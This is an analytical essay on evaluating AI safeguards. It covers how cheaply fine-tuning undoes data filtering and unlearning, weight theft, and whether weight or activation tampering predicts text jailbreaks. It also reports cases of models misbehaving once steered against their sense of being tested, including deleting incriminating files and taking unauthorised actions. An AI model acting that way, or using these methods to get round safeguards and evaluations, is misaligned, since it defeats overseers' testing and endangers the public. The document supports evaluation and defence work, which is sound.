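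The choice of questions also affects the results. Attacks on the filtered models' activations were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but failed when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks taught the models to guess better. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

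A model trained on filtered data can still use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models performed well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection, but no model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the passage. An attacker who already has the right document may gain less from the model, but might still want help applying the information.

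Removing only part of the training data on a subject may do little to stop a model from learning it well. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in gpt-oss's training. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had no such reduction, and found no sign that gpt-oss was worse at biology than its general ability would predict. This is weak evidence, because the two models differ in other ways.

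### The price of teaching a filtered model

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that the attacker has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model, which may be the harder part.

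They found a similar cost for models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing data. For the largest model, recovering the lost performance took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ operations each), or $47 to $79 of computing. The compute required rose with model size, from at most 0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters. These tests measured how well the models predict protein properties and did not directly measure the ability to cause harm.

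A developer can make relearning slower. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Every 50 training steps, they also took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. The ratio was 3 at 113 million parameters, so the method may work better in larger models.

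The table gives the compute used for recovery as a share of the compute used to train the model. I calculated the shares from the reported token counts and model sizes. The studies define recovery differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Model and safeguard | Fine-tuning needed | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| 1B text model, medicine filtered | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% |
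| 1B text model, medicine filtered and suppressed | 2.09 million tokens | 0.01% |
| 6.9B text model, biological threats filtered | Up to 305 million tokens | 0.06% |
| 3B protein model, viruses filtered | 14–24 exaFLOPs | 0.25–0.42% |

Even the twentyfold improvement is small in absolute terms, because processing 2.09 million tokens with a model of that size takes under a minute on one H100, a common AI chip. However, the suppressed model was still worse on medical questions than the merely filtered one after a considerably longer attack, so matching the loss on medical text does not fully restore medical ability.

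It is unclear whether filtering becomes a serious obstacle for large models. If recovery took 0.3% of the original training compute, it would cost about $300,000 for a model that cost $100 million to train. That would stop many individuals, but few companies or states. For the protein models, the share of training data needed for recovery grew with model size, but Maiwald and colleagues note that an earlier study of text models, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), found the opposite. That study also argues that a developer could teach the removed material back to a model fairly efficiently, while an adversary would still find this expensive. The prices above make me doubt that it would be expensive for an adversary if the model is small.

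### How closed weights get out

The simplest way for an adversary to get a model's weights is for the developer to publish them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that a major US lab returned to releasing open weights in the summer of 2026. Weights can also leak from people with permission to use them, as happened in 2023 with LLaMA, which Meta had meant to share only with approved researchers. An outsider can break in and copy the weights, and an employee can take them or help someone else do so. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fits on a one-terabyte portable drive.

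The standard framework for weight theft comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, a US research institute. Irregular's summary of the report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, describes 38 distinct ways to steal weights. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report considers attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. An evaluator can use the framework to ask which attackers a company could probably stop, which is more precise than asking whether the company is secure.

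There is little public evidence about where companies stand on this scale. The newest statement comes from RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extends the framework to the techniques and know-how behind a model. RAND writes that the measures at its lower levels resemble good industry practice that most leading developers "might already be implementing". This is a guess about protecting know-how, and it doesn't show that any company could keep its weights from a determined state. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check companies' claims about security, including protection against model theft. Until auditors do so, an evaluator should treat a company's own description of its security as unverified.

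Stolen know-how lowers $C_{\text{scratch}}$ but does not give an attacker the model's internal states. The same is true of distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse China-based AI companies of distilling leading US models. A distilled model has its own weights and generally its own coordinates, so a steering vector from the original would probably not work in it. The harmful behaviour might still carry over, and the evaluator would have to test for it separately.

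### The gap between open and closed models

Stolen weights are most valuable when no comparable model is freely available. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first public closed model that matched an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index of general ability. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Other measures give somewhat longer lags, especially for hacking. The table includes two from the research group behind Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

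| Ability measured | When | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General, US open models only, Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| General, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
| Length of tasks, Mozilla | September 2026 | Fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
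| Hacking, AISI | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |

On these figures, someone who stole the best public closed model would be about three months ahead of the free alternatives in general ability and perhaps six months ahead in hacking. Someone who stole an unreleased model could gain more, since companies may reach a given score well before they publish anything.

The lag also limits how long keeping a model's weights secret protects the public. Even if the weights never leak, an open model of similar ability will probably appear within months, and TamperBench's results suggest that the open model's refusals will be easy to remove. Running it may also be cheap. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack on a company network, using 100 million tokens, costs $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could make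 about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

An evaluator should therefore date any cost estimate and name the best open alternative at the time. If a stronger open model comes out the following month, the evaluator needs to revise the estimate of what an attacker gains from these weights, even though the evaluated model has not changed.

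## Using tests with more access to predict attacks with less

A company that sells only text access to its model can still fine-tune and steer the model before release. Suppose the model resists every prompt the staff try but misbehaves as soon as they change its weights or activations. The company then needs to know how well that failure predicts text attacks that nobody has found yet.

The worst behaviour an evaluator elicits with text tests is only a lower bound on the worst that some prompt could elicit. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, propose narrowing the gap between the two with "tampering" attacks, which change activations or weights. They compare this to designing a building for several times its expected load. The comparison works only if tampering and text attacks exploit related weaknesses, and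 the paper's experiments test whether they do.

### Recovering suppressed biology knowledge

Che and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 70% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that someone could misuse. Random guessing would score about 25%. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose its knowledge of one subject while keeping the rest, and saved eight versions from each training run. With one publicly released model, they had 65 models in total.

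They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Of the five text attacks, two used gradients to choose tokens, one searched for adversarial text that the model itself rates as likely, one had another model write and improve a suffix, and one was a handwritten introduction posing as an answer key. The six tampering attacks were:

- changing the input embeddings
- changing the activations at layer 5
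- deleting 15% of the weights
- fine-tuning on Wikipedia text
- fine-tuning on biology papers with LoRA
- fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers

Each attack had to work for every question at once. Fort showed that an attacker who optimises vectors for one input can dictate the output, so a correct answer obtained that way would not show that the model knew it.

The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the original model and for the best version from five of the eight methods.

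| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM (imitates a model without the knowledge) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU (disturbs activations on hazardous text) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| PB&J (removes directions the subject relies on) | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| TAR (trains against simulated fine-tuning) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

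Only TAR kept most of the knowledge suppressed, and it also made the model's writing less fluent. Fine-tuning removed more than 30 percentage points of protection from every method that preserved general ability. Che and colleagues state that this took at most 16 steps, although their appendix also lists runs of 25 and 50 steps. For six of the eight methods, one step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised the score by more than 25 points. One step on harmless text could hardly have taught the model the missing material, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

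Tampering also took little compute. By the paper's count, the fine-tuning attacks needed 1 to 16 forward passes through the model, while GCG needed 5,120 to 25,600.

### Bounds and forecasts

To see whether success with one attack correlates with success with another, Che and colleagues tabulated the rise in score for each model (rows) under each attack (columns). They gave more weight to models with better unlearning. They then used principal component analysis to find a few combinations of columns that account for most of the variation, and three combinations explained 89% of it.

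Vulnerability to one attack therefore helps predict vulnerability to others, but the choice of attacks inflates the 89% figure. The five text attacks correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, so together they add little more variety than one attack would. Tampering attacks correlated less, both with text attacks and with each other.

An evaluator could fine-tune a model on biology papers to get a rough upper bound on how well text attacks would work. The better of two versions of this fine-tuning matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a private text attack that AISI had kept from the researchers building the defences. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

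The bound can be very loose. With circuit breaking, the best tampering attack raised the score by 40 points and the best text attack raised it by 2, so using the tampering result to estimate the text result would give a number twenty times too high.

Weaker tampering predicted attacks better than stronger tampering did. Changing the embeddings or activations, deleting weights, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia all tended to succeed on the same models as text attacks. Only deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia correlated clearly with the success of the AISI attack. Weaker tampering may predict better because mild damage reveals how shallow the suppression is, while strong fine-tuning restores so much knowledge in nearly every model that the results hardly differ between models.

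Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering improves predictions for an evaluator who already has some text attacks. They used linear regression to predict the success of the best text attack, and checked the predictions on models from an unlearning method left out of the regression. With four predictors, predicted and actual success correlated at $r = 0.77$ without tampering attacks and $r = 0.83$ with them (about 59% and 69% of the variance). They suspect that this understates the benefit, because the two strongest text attacks resemble each other (correlation 0.88) and a new attack might resemble neither. Tampering did not improve predictions of the average text attack.

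### How far the result extends

The 65 models all derive from one model with 8 billion parameters, and eight versions saved during the same training run have much in common, so the models do not provide 65 independent tests. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat their p-values as formal tests.

The 64-out-of-65 result is weaker evidence if the models aren't independent. If all 65 were independent, the one exception would put the upper limit on the true exception rate at about 7%, with 95% confidence. If they amounted to only eight independent cases, the upper limit would be 31% even with no exceptions. Neither limit applies to a different base model or to a text attack unlike those in the study.

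The forecasts also depended on the task. On a separate AISI test of biology ability, the WMDP-Bio score correlated with the result at 0.64. Once Che and colleagues removed that effect, most tampering attacks predicted little of what remained. Results from tampering with a model's refusals on weapons questions therefore may not predict the results of text attacks on, say, its handling of private data.

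They then repeated the study on refusals, with nine variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but nine models leave little variation to explain. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five text attacks on all but one variant, whose developer had deliberately removed its refusals. The correlation between tampering and text attacks was no longer clear.

Tampering results correlated with the success of Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the security company Haize Labs, but tampering did not generally outperform it. The tampering tests used a single turn, so they did not provide an upper bound on the success of an attacker who can hold a conversation.

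### Where steering fails to predict a text attack

The "Here" experiment by Mishra and colleagues, described earlier for two models, seems to contradict the idea that tampering can predict text attacks. The table gives the share of replies without a stock refusal phrase for all seven models they tested. The last model is the version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that underwent latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand changes to its activations.

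| Model | No attack | "Here" attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 (270M) | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 16.1% | 96% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99% |
| The same, with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91% |

If an evaluator had seen only the 99% success rate under steering for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct and predicted that a text attack would be easy, the prediction would have been correct. The same prediction for the last model, based on its 91% rate, would have been wrong, at least for this attack. Mishra and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should report success with text and success with steering separately.

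The first three models produced no refusal phrase in about half the cases before any attack, so their high scores are weaker evidence of the attacks' effect than Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores are.

### Why the two results are compatible

Che and colleagues asked whether models that are more vulnerable to tampering also tend to be more vulnerable to text. Mishra and colleagues asked whether success with steering implies that text will work on a particular model. The answer can be yes to the first question and no to the second, as in the table above. Across its seven models, I calculate a correlation of 0.94 between the steering and "Here" scores, but it falls to −0.25 without the last model.

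Almost the whole correlation comes from the one model for which steering gave the wrong prediction. Steering succeeded 91% of the time on that model, which on its own would suggest the model is vulnerable, but the text attack had by far its lowest success rate there. The model still strengthens the correlation, which depends on differences between models, because it also had the lowest steering success in a range of only 91% to 100%.

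Bayes' rule makes it easier to see how much a failed tampering test should change an evaluator's mind:

$$\frac{P(V \mid F)}{P(\text{not } V \mid F)} = \frac{P(V)}{P(\text{not } V)} \times \frac{P(F \mid V)}{P(F \mid \text{not } V)}$$

Here $V$ means that a practical text attack exists, and $F$ means that the model fails the tampering test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 past models were vulnerable to such a text attack. Of these 30, 29 failed the test, as did 63 of the other 70. Then 29 of the 92 models that failed were vulnerable, or 32%, which is barely above the 30% an evaluator would have assumed without the test. Of the eight models that passed, one was vulnerable, or 12.5%.

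A pass can therefore be much more informative than a failure. The benchmark by Hossain and colleagues suggests that this also holds for real tests, because all 21 of its models became highly harmful under some form of tampering. When every model fails, the last fraction in the formula equals one, so a failure is uninformative. An evaluator can learn more from a graded measure, such as the number of fine-tuning steps or the steering strength needed to cause the behaviour. A pass counts only if the model still works, since a model too damaged to write fluently may pass for that reason.

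### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when tampering succeeds but no practical text attack exists. It can lead a company to delay a release or train against a weakness that customers cannot exploit. The latent-trained Llama looks like a false alarm, but one failed text attack cannot establish that, because a new text attack could succeed and show that the warning was correct. Che and colleagues included a Llama-3-8B model with latent adversarial training among the nine models they studied. They report that every safety-tuned model in the group was open to attack, with fine-tuning and Cascade especially effective.

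A miss occurs when a text attack succeeds although the tampering test found nothing or found less. Misses are easier to confirm because the evaluator has a working prompt. A poor tampering search can cause them. For example, a steering test at one layer may overlook a weakness at another, or use a vector so large that it ruins the replies. Misses can also occur because the text attack has something the tampering test lacks, such as several turns to build up a request.

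| Result | Tampering | Text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct warning | Succeeds | Succeeds | Llama-3-8B-Instruct under steering and "Here" |
| Apparent false alarm | Succeeds | Fails so far | Latent-trained Llama under steering and "Here" |
| Miss | Does less than text | Succeeds | Five of 65 models under AISI's private attack |
| Correct reassurance | Fails | Fails | Needs a model that remains useful |

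Before relying on a tampering test, an evaluator can measure both error rates on earlier models. The check should hold out whole model families and whole types of text attack, since the test will have to handle new models and new attacks. The evaluator should also set the threshold for failure before looking at the text-attack results.

### Developers who steer their own models

AI companies also use steering to predict how a model will behave with ordinary text when nobody is attacking it. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

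Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to remove this effect. The researchers chose 14 vectors that they thought might represent the model's sense of being tested. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences in activations between paired prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real one. The researchers steered against each vector at every token.

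On 100 scenarios that offered an opportunity for misconduct, Sonnet 4.5 without steering mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Steering against any of the vectors made it mention tests less often, and some vectors also made it misbehave, in up to 8–9% of scenarios. Steering with ten random features produced no misconduct. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of scenarios without steering.

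The random features make it less likely that any strong disturbance would have had this effect. But the researchers matched the random features' lengths to those of the ten chosen features, not to those of the four vectors from paired prompts, so the control is weaker for those four. The 8–9% is also the highest of 14 results. Even if every vector had a true rate of 4%, the highest of 14 independent runs would reach 8% about half the time.

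Steering raised misconduct from zero to a few percent on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misconduct stayed at zero on scenarios about financial crime. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly, which Anthropic takes as a sign that later training improved the model's conduct in ways that did not depend on recognising tests. In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about it first, though Anthropic notes that the steering might simply have impaired its reasoning.

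Newer results complicate the interpretation. In June 2026, Anthropic reported steering Claude Mythos 5 with three vectors and five controls on 200 scenarios, chosen partly because the model often mentioned being tested in them. The controls came from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. One of the three vectors clearly reduced mentions of testing and increased misconduct. But Anthropic describes the controls' effects on misconduct as comparable or smaller, so part of the increase may come from steering in general.

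The vectors may also represent more than one thing. One vector used for both models is meant to separate testing from conversation, but the same card cites a finding by Aranguri and Bloom that it may also make a model more conversational and friendly. A friendlier model might comply more often even if it still suspects a test.

Steering in both directions helps check whether an effect is specific to the concept being steered. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Qwen3-30B-Thinking against and towards the sense of being tested. The model's self-preservation score fell from 33.2% without steering to 22.4% and 27.0%, respectively. If awareness of the test had been hiding the bias, suppressing that awareness should have raised the score. Since steering in either direction lowered it, the change probably reflects noise or a general effect of steering.

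### Whether the steered behaviour would appear in real use

No prompt is likely to reproduce these steered states exactly, but the companies want to know whether an ordinary situation that does not look like a test would lead to the same misconduct. After steering modestly increased Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation with misuse, Anthropic gave two interpretations, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in realistic use than the tests suggested. Or suspicion might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be suspicious of real attempts too. Mowshowitz comments that it should not be hard to test which is right.

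The second interpretation has some support in principle. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if the task itself makes the model suspicious, it will also do so in deployment, so the test remains representative. Suspicion caused by a fake email address or a simulated tool would not carry over to deployment, because a real setting would not contain those clues. An evaluator should therefore vary the clues separately from the task.

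Anthropic came close to such a test with Mythos 5. Scenarios based on real coding sessions made the model less suspicious than invented scenarios did, but more suspicious than genuine sessions did. Anthropic had no real transcripts of the most serious situations for comparison, and said it could not yet tell whether the model would suspect a test in those situations too.

It had better evidence about some harmless habits in a different version of the model. During coding training, that version often seemed to register that its work would be graded, and in its replies it called minor decisions judgement calls and advertised its own good conduct. Steering against this awareness reduced both habits, as did rewriting the training prompts to look more like real use. The change in text had the effect that the steering results predicted, but the measured awareness fell only modestly, so the rewritten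 prompts may have worked partly through another mechanism.

A model that believes it is being tested does not always behave better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model's activations suggested that it thought the environment was fake, and it took an unauthorised action anyway. The card also covers a test of whether models take dangerous actions after concluding that their setting is not real. If a model can mistake a real system for a simulation, some of the risk in deployment comes from this belief, and steering against the belief during a test would hide that risk.

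To check a steering result, an evaluator can write more realistic versions of the scenarios in which steering caused misconduct and run them without steering. Detecting a lower rate of misconduct requires more scenarios. If the true rate is 8%, 36 scenarios give a 95% chance of at least one case of misconduct, but if it is 2%, the same chance requires 149.

Another approach is to steer a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trains models to act differently under evaluation. An evaluator can steer such a model during a test and compare its behaviour with what it does when nothing suggests a test. If steering fails to reveal the trained difference, a reassuring steering result on a commercial model deserves less confidence.

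## Choosing the access level that sets the bar

A model can pass every text test but fail every test that changes its weights, so a company has to decide which failures it must fix before release. It does this by setting an access bar, which specifies an adversary's kind of access and budget. The model must withstand that adversary before the company treats a finding as handled. Researchers disagree about where to set the bar, partly because they have different deployments in mind.

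### Matching the users' interface

Most customers can influence a model only through text, and Mishra and colleagues argue that safety conclusions should reflect this. They say that failure under steering shows that a model is sensitive to internal changes, but is evidence of risk from ordinary users only if those users can modify activations. They compare steering to a brain-computer interface, which can move a muscle by external stimulation rather than through the person's own motor control. A company that required its models to withstand steering could spend months on a weakness that none of its customers can exploit, while leaving ordinary jailbreaks unfixed.

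The comparison with stimulating a muscle also supports the other side. Stimulation proves that the muscle works, and a steered model that reliably answers dangerous questions correctly must have the knowledge to do so. A text attack would only have to elicit the same answers in another way. The theorem by Mishra and colleagues does not rule this out, and they leave for future work how close a prompt can bring a model to a steered state.

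Interfaces also change. A result from a text-only interface may no longer hold once the company adds image uploads or logit bias, so a bar set at interface-level access requires retesting after each such addition.

Mishra and colleagues argue that the bar should depend on how a model is deployed, because they consider steering a real risk wherever an adversary can intervene on activations directly, as with open weights. For a closed service, they would set the bar by what an adversary can do with text alone.

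### Testing beyond the expected load

Che and colleagues start from a principle of safety engineering, for which they cite *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, a 2006 article by Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson. Engineers should test a safety-critical system under stresses at least as extreme as those it will meet in use, and preferably more extreme. A safety factor expresses the margin as a ratio. For a model and one kind of access $A$, it would be

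$$k_A = \frac{C_A(M)}{b_A}$$

where $C_A(M)$ is the smallest budget with which an attack succeeds and $b_A$ is the largest budget the evaluator expects an attacker to have. If attackers will send at most 1,000 queries and the cheapest working attack takes 5,000, the factor is five.

The best argument for a margin is that evaluators miss attacks. They can only estimate $C_A(M)$ from the attacks they tried, and a better attack would lower the estimate. Past errors give some idea of how large the margin should be. Developers of tamper-resistant models have sometimes overestimated the models' resistance to fine-tuning so much that a safety factor of five would have been too small.

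Building loads are an imperfect guide because an attacker searches for weak points and snow does not. A safety factor also compares two amounts on the same scale, such as five thousand queries and one thousand, but editing the weights is not a multiple of sending text. An evaluator who moves from text attacks to tampering is running a different test, and its value for a closed service depends on how well tampering predicted text attacks on earlier models. Che and colleagues write that it is not yet clear how to turn evaluation results into recommendations for action.

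### Preparing for the greatest access anyone may gain

A third position is that a company should assume an adversary may one day hold the weights, because it can close an account or withdraw a feature but cannot recall a stolen copy. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (European Commission, 2025) contains a version of this idea. Companies that sign it must protect a model's weights until they release them publicly or securely delete them.

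Supporters can also appeal to a principle from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about the system except the key.

Kerckhoffs's principle supports a lower bar than full access to the weights for a closed model, because the weights act as the key and the principle allows a system to rely on a secret key. It would not allow the system to rely on the secrecy of a system prompt, a filter's design or the method for finding a refusal direction. The analogy fails after a theft, because an army can replace a stolen key quickly, while a company would have to train new weights. That is a good reason to guard the weights closely, but it does not show that a model can be made safe once stolen.

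The principle does require the text test to include prompts that the evaluator optimised with full knowledge of the model, because someone who had stolen the weights could use gradients to search for prompts on the exact model, then send those prompts to the live service as an ordinary customer.

Stolen weights also give their holder an advantage for less time than the phrase "while the weights exist" implies. If the risk of theft is 2% a year, it adds up to 9.6% over five years. But open models have recently matched the general ability of the best public closed models after about 93 days, and the risk of theft over that period is 0.5%. The code similarly exempts a model from the security commitment once its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open model. Open models take longer to catch up in hacking ability. Prompts aimed at the live service remain a danger until the company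 retires the model.

### Why a bar needs a budget

Without a limit on the attacker, no bar can separate a good model from a bad one. An adversary who chooses every input vector can reach any final state in a typical transformer, and one with unlimited fine-tuning can teach the model whatever they like. Let $H(a(M))$ be the harmfulness of model $M$ under attack $a$. The quantity to test is

$$H^*(A, b) = \max_{a \in A,\ \mathrm{cost}(a) \leq b} H(a(M))$$

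and the model meets the bar if $H^*(A, b)$ stays below a threshold $h$. As $b$ grows, $H^*$ can only rise.

The units depend on the kind of access.

| Access | What the budget should limit | Example of a budget |
|---|---|---|
| Text, with or without logits | Queries, turns, prompt length, accounts | 10,000 attempts from 100 accounts |
| Written embeddings or activations | Size of the change relative to normal activations, layers, positions, search steps | The largest vector the server accepts |
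| Fine-tuning service | Examples, steps, jobs, price | 16 steps and 128 examples, as Che and colleagues used |
| Full weights | Money, computing, skill, time, the loss of ability an attacker would accept | Millions of dollars, as OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss |

The first row assumes that a provider catches 1% of attempts and closes the account each time. An attacker gets about 100 attempts per account on average, so 100 accounts allow about 10,000. Better monitoring reduces that number without changing the model. If the provider caught 10% of attempts, the same 100 accounts would allow about 1,000.

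For written activations, the right limit on vector size depends on why the evaluator is steering. If customers can submit vectors, the limit is whatever the server enforces, so a vector 77 times the natural difference is fair if the server accepts it. If nobody outside the company can write activations, and the evaluator steers only to predict text attacks, the evaluator should use the vector size that gave the best predictions on earlier models. That size may be much smaller than the one that causes the most harm.

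Failed attempts count towards the budget, so an attack that takes 16 steps after a search over 40 settings has used up to 640 steps. An attacker using a paid service would have paid for all of them.

### The cost of a bar in the wrong place

Two defences from the biology experiments by Che and colleagues show how the choice of bar can change which model looks better. The first three score columns measure ability, and the last two measure how much hazardous knowledge the best attacks recovered.

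| Model | MMLU | AGIEval (exam questions) | MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | WMDP-Bio, best text attack | WMDP-Bio, best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 41% | 7.8 | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 61% | 44% | 7.6 | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 54% | 31% | 1.2 | 29% | 36% |

Circuit breaking and TAR protect equally well against text attacks, but TAR leaves a model that can hardly hold a conversation. A company that sells only text access should choose circuit breaking. If it required resistance to fine-tuning, it would reject circuit breaking and choose the nearly useless TAR model.

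Che and colleagues combine forgetting and ability in a single score:

$$S = \frac{\text{fall in WMDP-Bio} - \text{fall in general ability}}{\text{largest useful fall in WMDP-Bio}}$$

General ability is a weighted average, with half the weight on MT-Bench because it also measures fluency. With the inputs in percentage points, circuit breaking scores $(44 - 1)/45 = 0.96$ and TAR scores $(42 - 38)/45 = 0.09$. The score does not include attacks, so circuit breaking would also rank higher for an open release, even though one low-compute fine-tuning run restores most of the knowledge in that setting.

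A bar that is too high can also make a model refuse too much. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. A stricter filter stops 90 of the harmful requests instead of 80, but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests instead of 0.1%. It therefore stops ten more harmful requests and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones. That trade may be worth making for weapons questions, but it clearly isn't for rude jokes.

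Some safeguards are expensive to run but don't make the model less useful. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead. The company introduced it for a model approaching OpenAI's threshold for critical hacking ability, and the same expense would be hard to justify for a weak model.

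Meta's safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 is an example of setting the bar too low. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of the testing do not mention tampering attacks, although Meta was about to let anyone download and alter the models. A text-only test of the circuit-broken model would similarly have missed most of the knowledge that someone with the weights could recover.

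One of the two mistakes is harder to correct than the other. A company can loosen a filter that blocks too much, and it can usually patch a closed model after an unexpected jailbreak, but it cannot take back an open release.

### What the EU code and OpenAI's documents assume

The EU code is voluntary and offers the makers of the most capable models one way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers few companies: in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text with a statement by its chairs, the chairs explain that they drafted it for about 5 to 15 providers. The code does not name a single adversary. Different provisions call for different ones:

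| Provision | Adversary or access |
|---|---|
| Safety measures | Attackers who jailbreak or fine-tune, taking the release strategy into account |
| Drawing out a model's abilities | At least the skill of the misuse actors in the risk scenario |
| Protecting the weights | Outside attackers other than states, insiders, and other expected attackers |
| Evaluation teams | Activations, gradients and logits where appropriate, and the version with the fewest safety measures |

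The code's bar for safety measures depends on how the company releases the model, broadly as Mishra and colleagues recommend. The code also requires a safety margin, which is closer to the view of Che and colleagues. The margin must allow for improvements in ability after the test, evaluations that failed to draw out what the model can do, and attackers who get around the safeguards, but the code gives no figure for it. On theft, the code leaves each company to decide whether state attackers count as "expected".

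The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying law on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent companies the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can also run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that this access is necessary but not sufficient, because the companies still decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. Nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy to make these choices visible without prescribing them.

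Signatories must give the AI Office a detailed justification for going ahead, including the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would fail. That partly answers the complaint, but a company could meet the requirement without stating a budget for each kind of access. An access bar would fit naturally in Martino Lena's taxonomy.

The code's word "appropriate" also leaves open how much access evaluators need. Charnock and colleagues suggest text access and basic information for a minor update, logits or fine-tuning for a significant jump in ability, and full access when ability changes by a large step or the release decision depends on the results. The code is more specific about time, giving at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

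OpenAI's November 2026 framework, *Managing frontier AI risk*, varies safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. So the model itself is a main concern at the first two stages, and outside attackers become central at the third.

OpenAI also sets stricter requirements for more severe risks. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards before release.

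An evaluator should record a framework's version as well as its name. The Future of Life Institute (2025) based its comparison of companies on version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. By August 2026, OpenAI was already rewriting its policy.

### A procedure for choosing the bar

1. List the people who could get each kind of access, including staff, contractors, intruders and the operators of any service that hosts the model. List what the model can reach too, such as tools and networks.
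2. Estimate how long each kind of access will last. A fine-tuned model can outlive the service that produced it, and stolen weights have no end date.
3. Estimate what it costs to gain the access and then to carry out the attack.
4. Describe the worst plausible harm, and ask whether an attacker could cause it just as easily with another model.
5. Ask whether the company could undo the release. If not, use a larger safety margin and test before release whatever the company would otherwise learn from monitoring.

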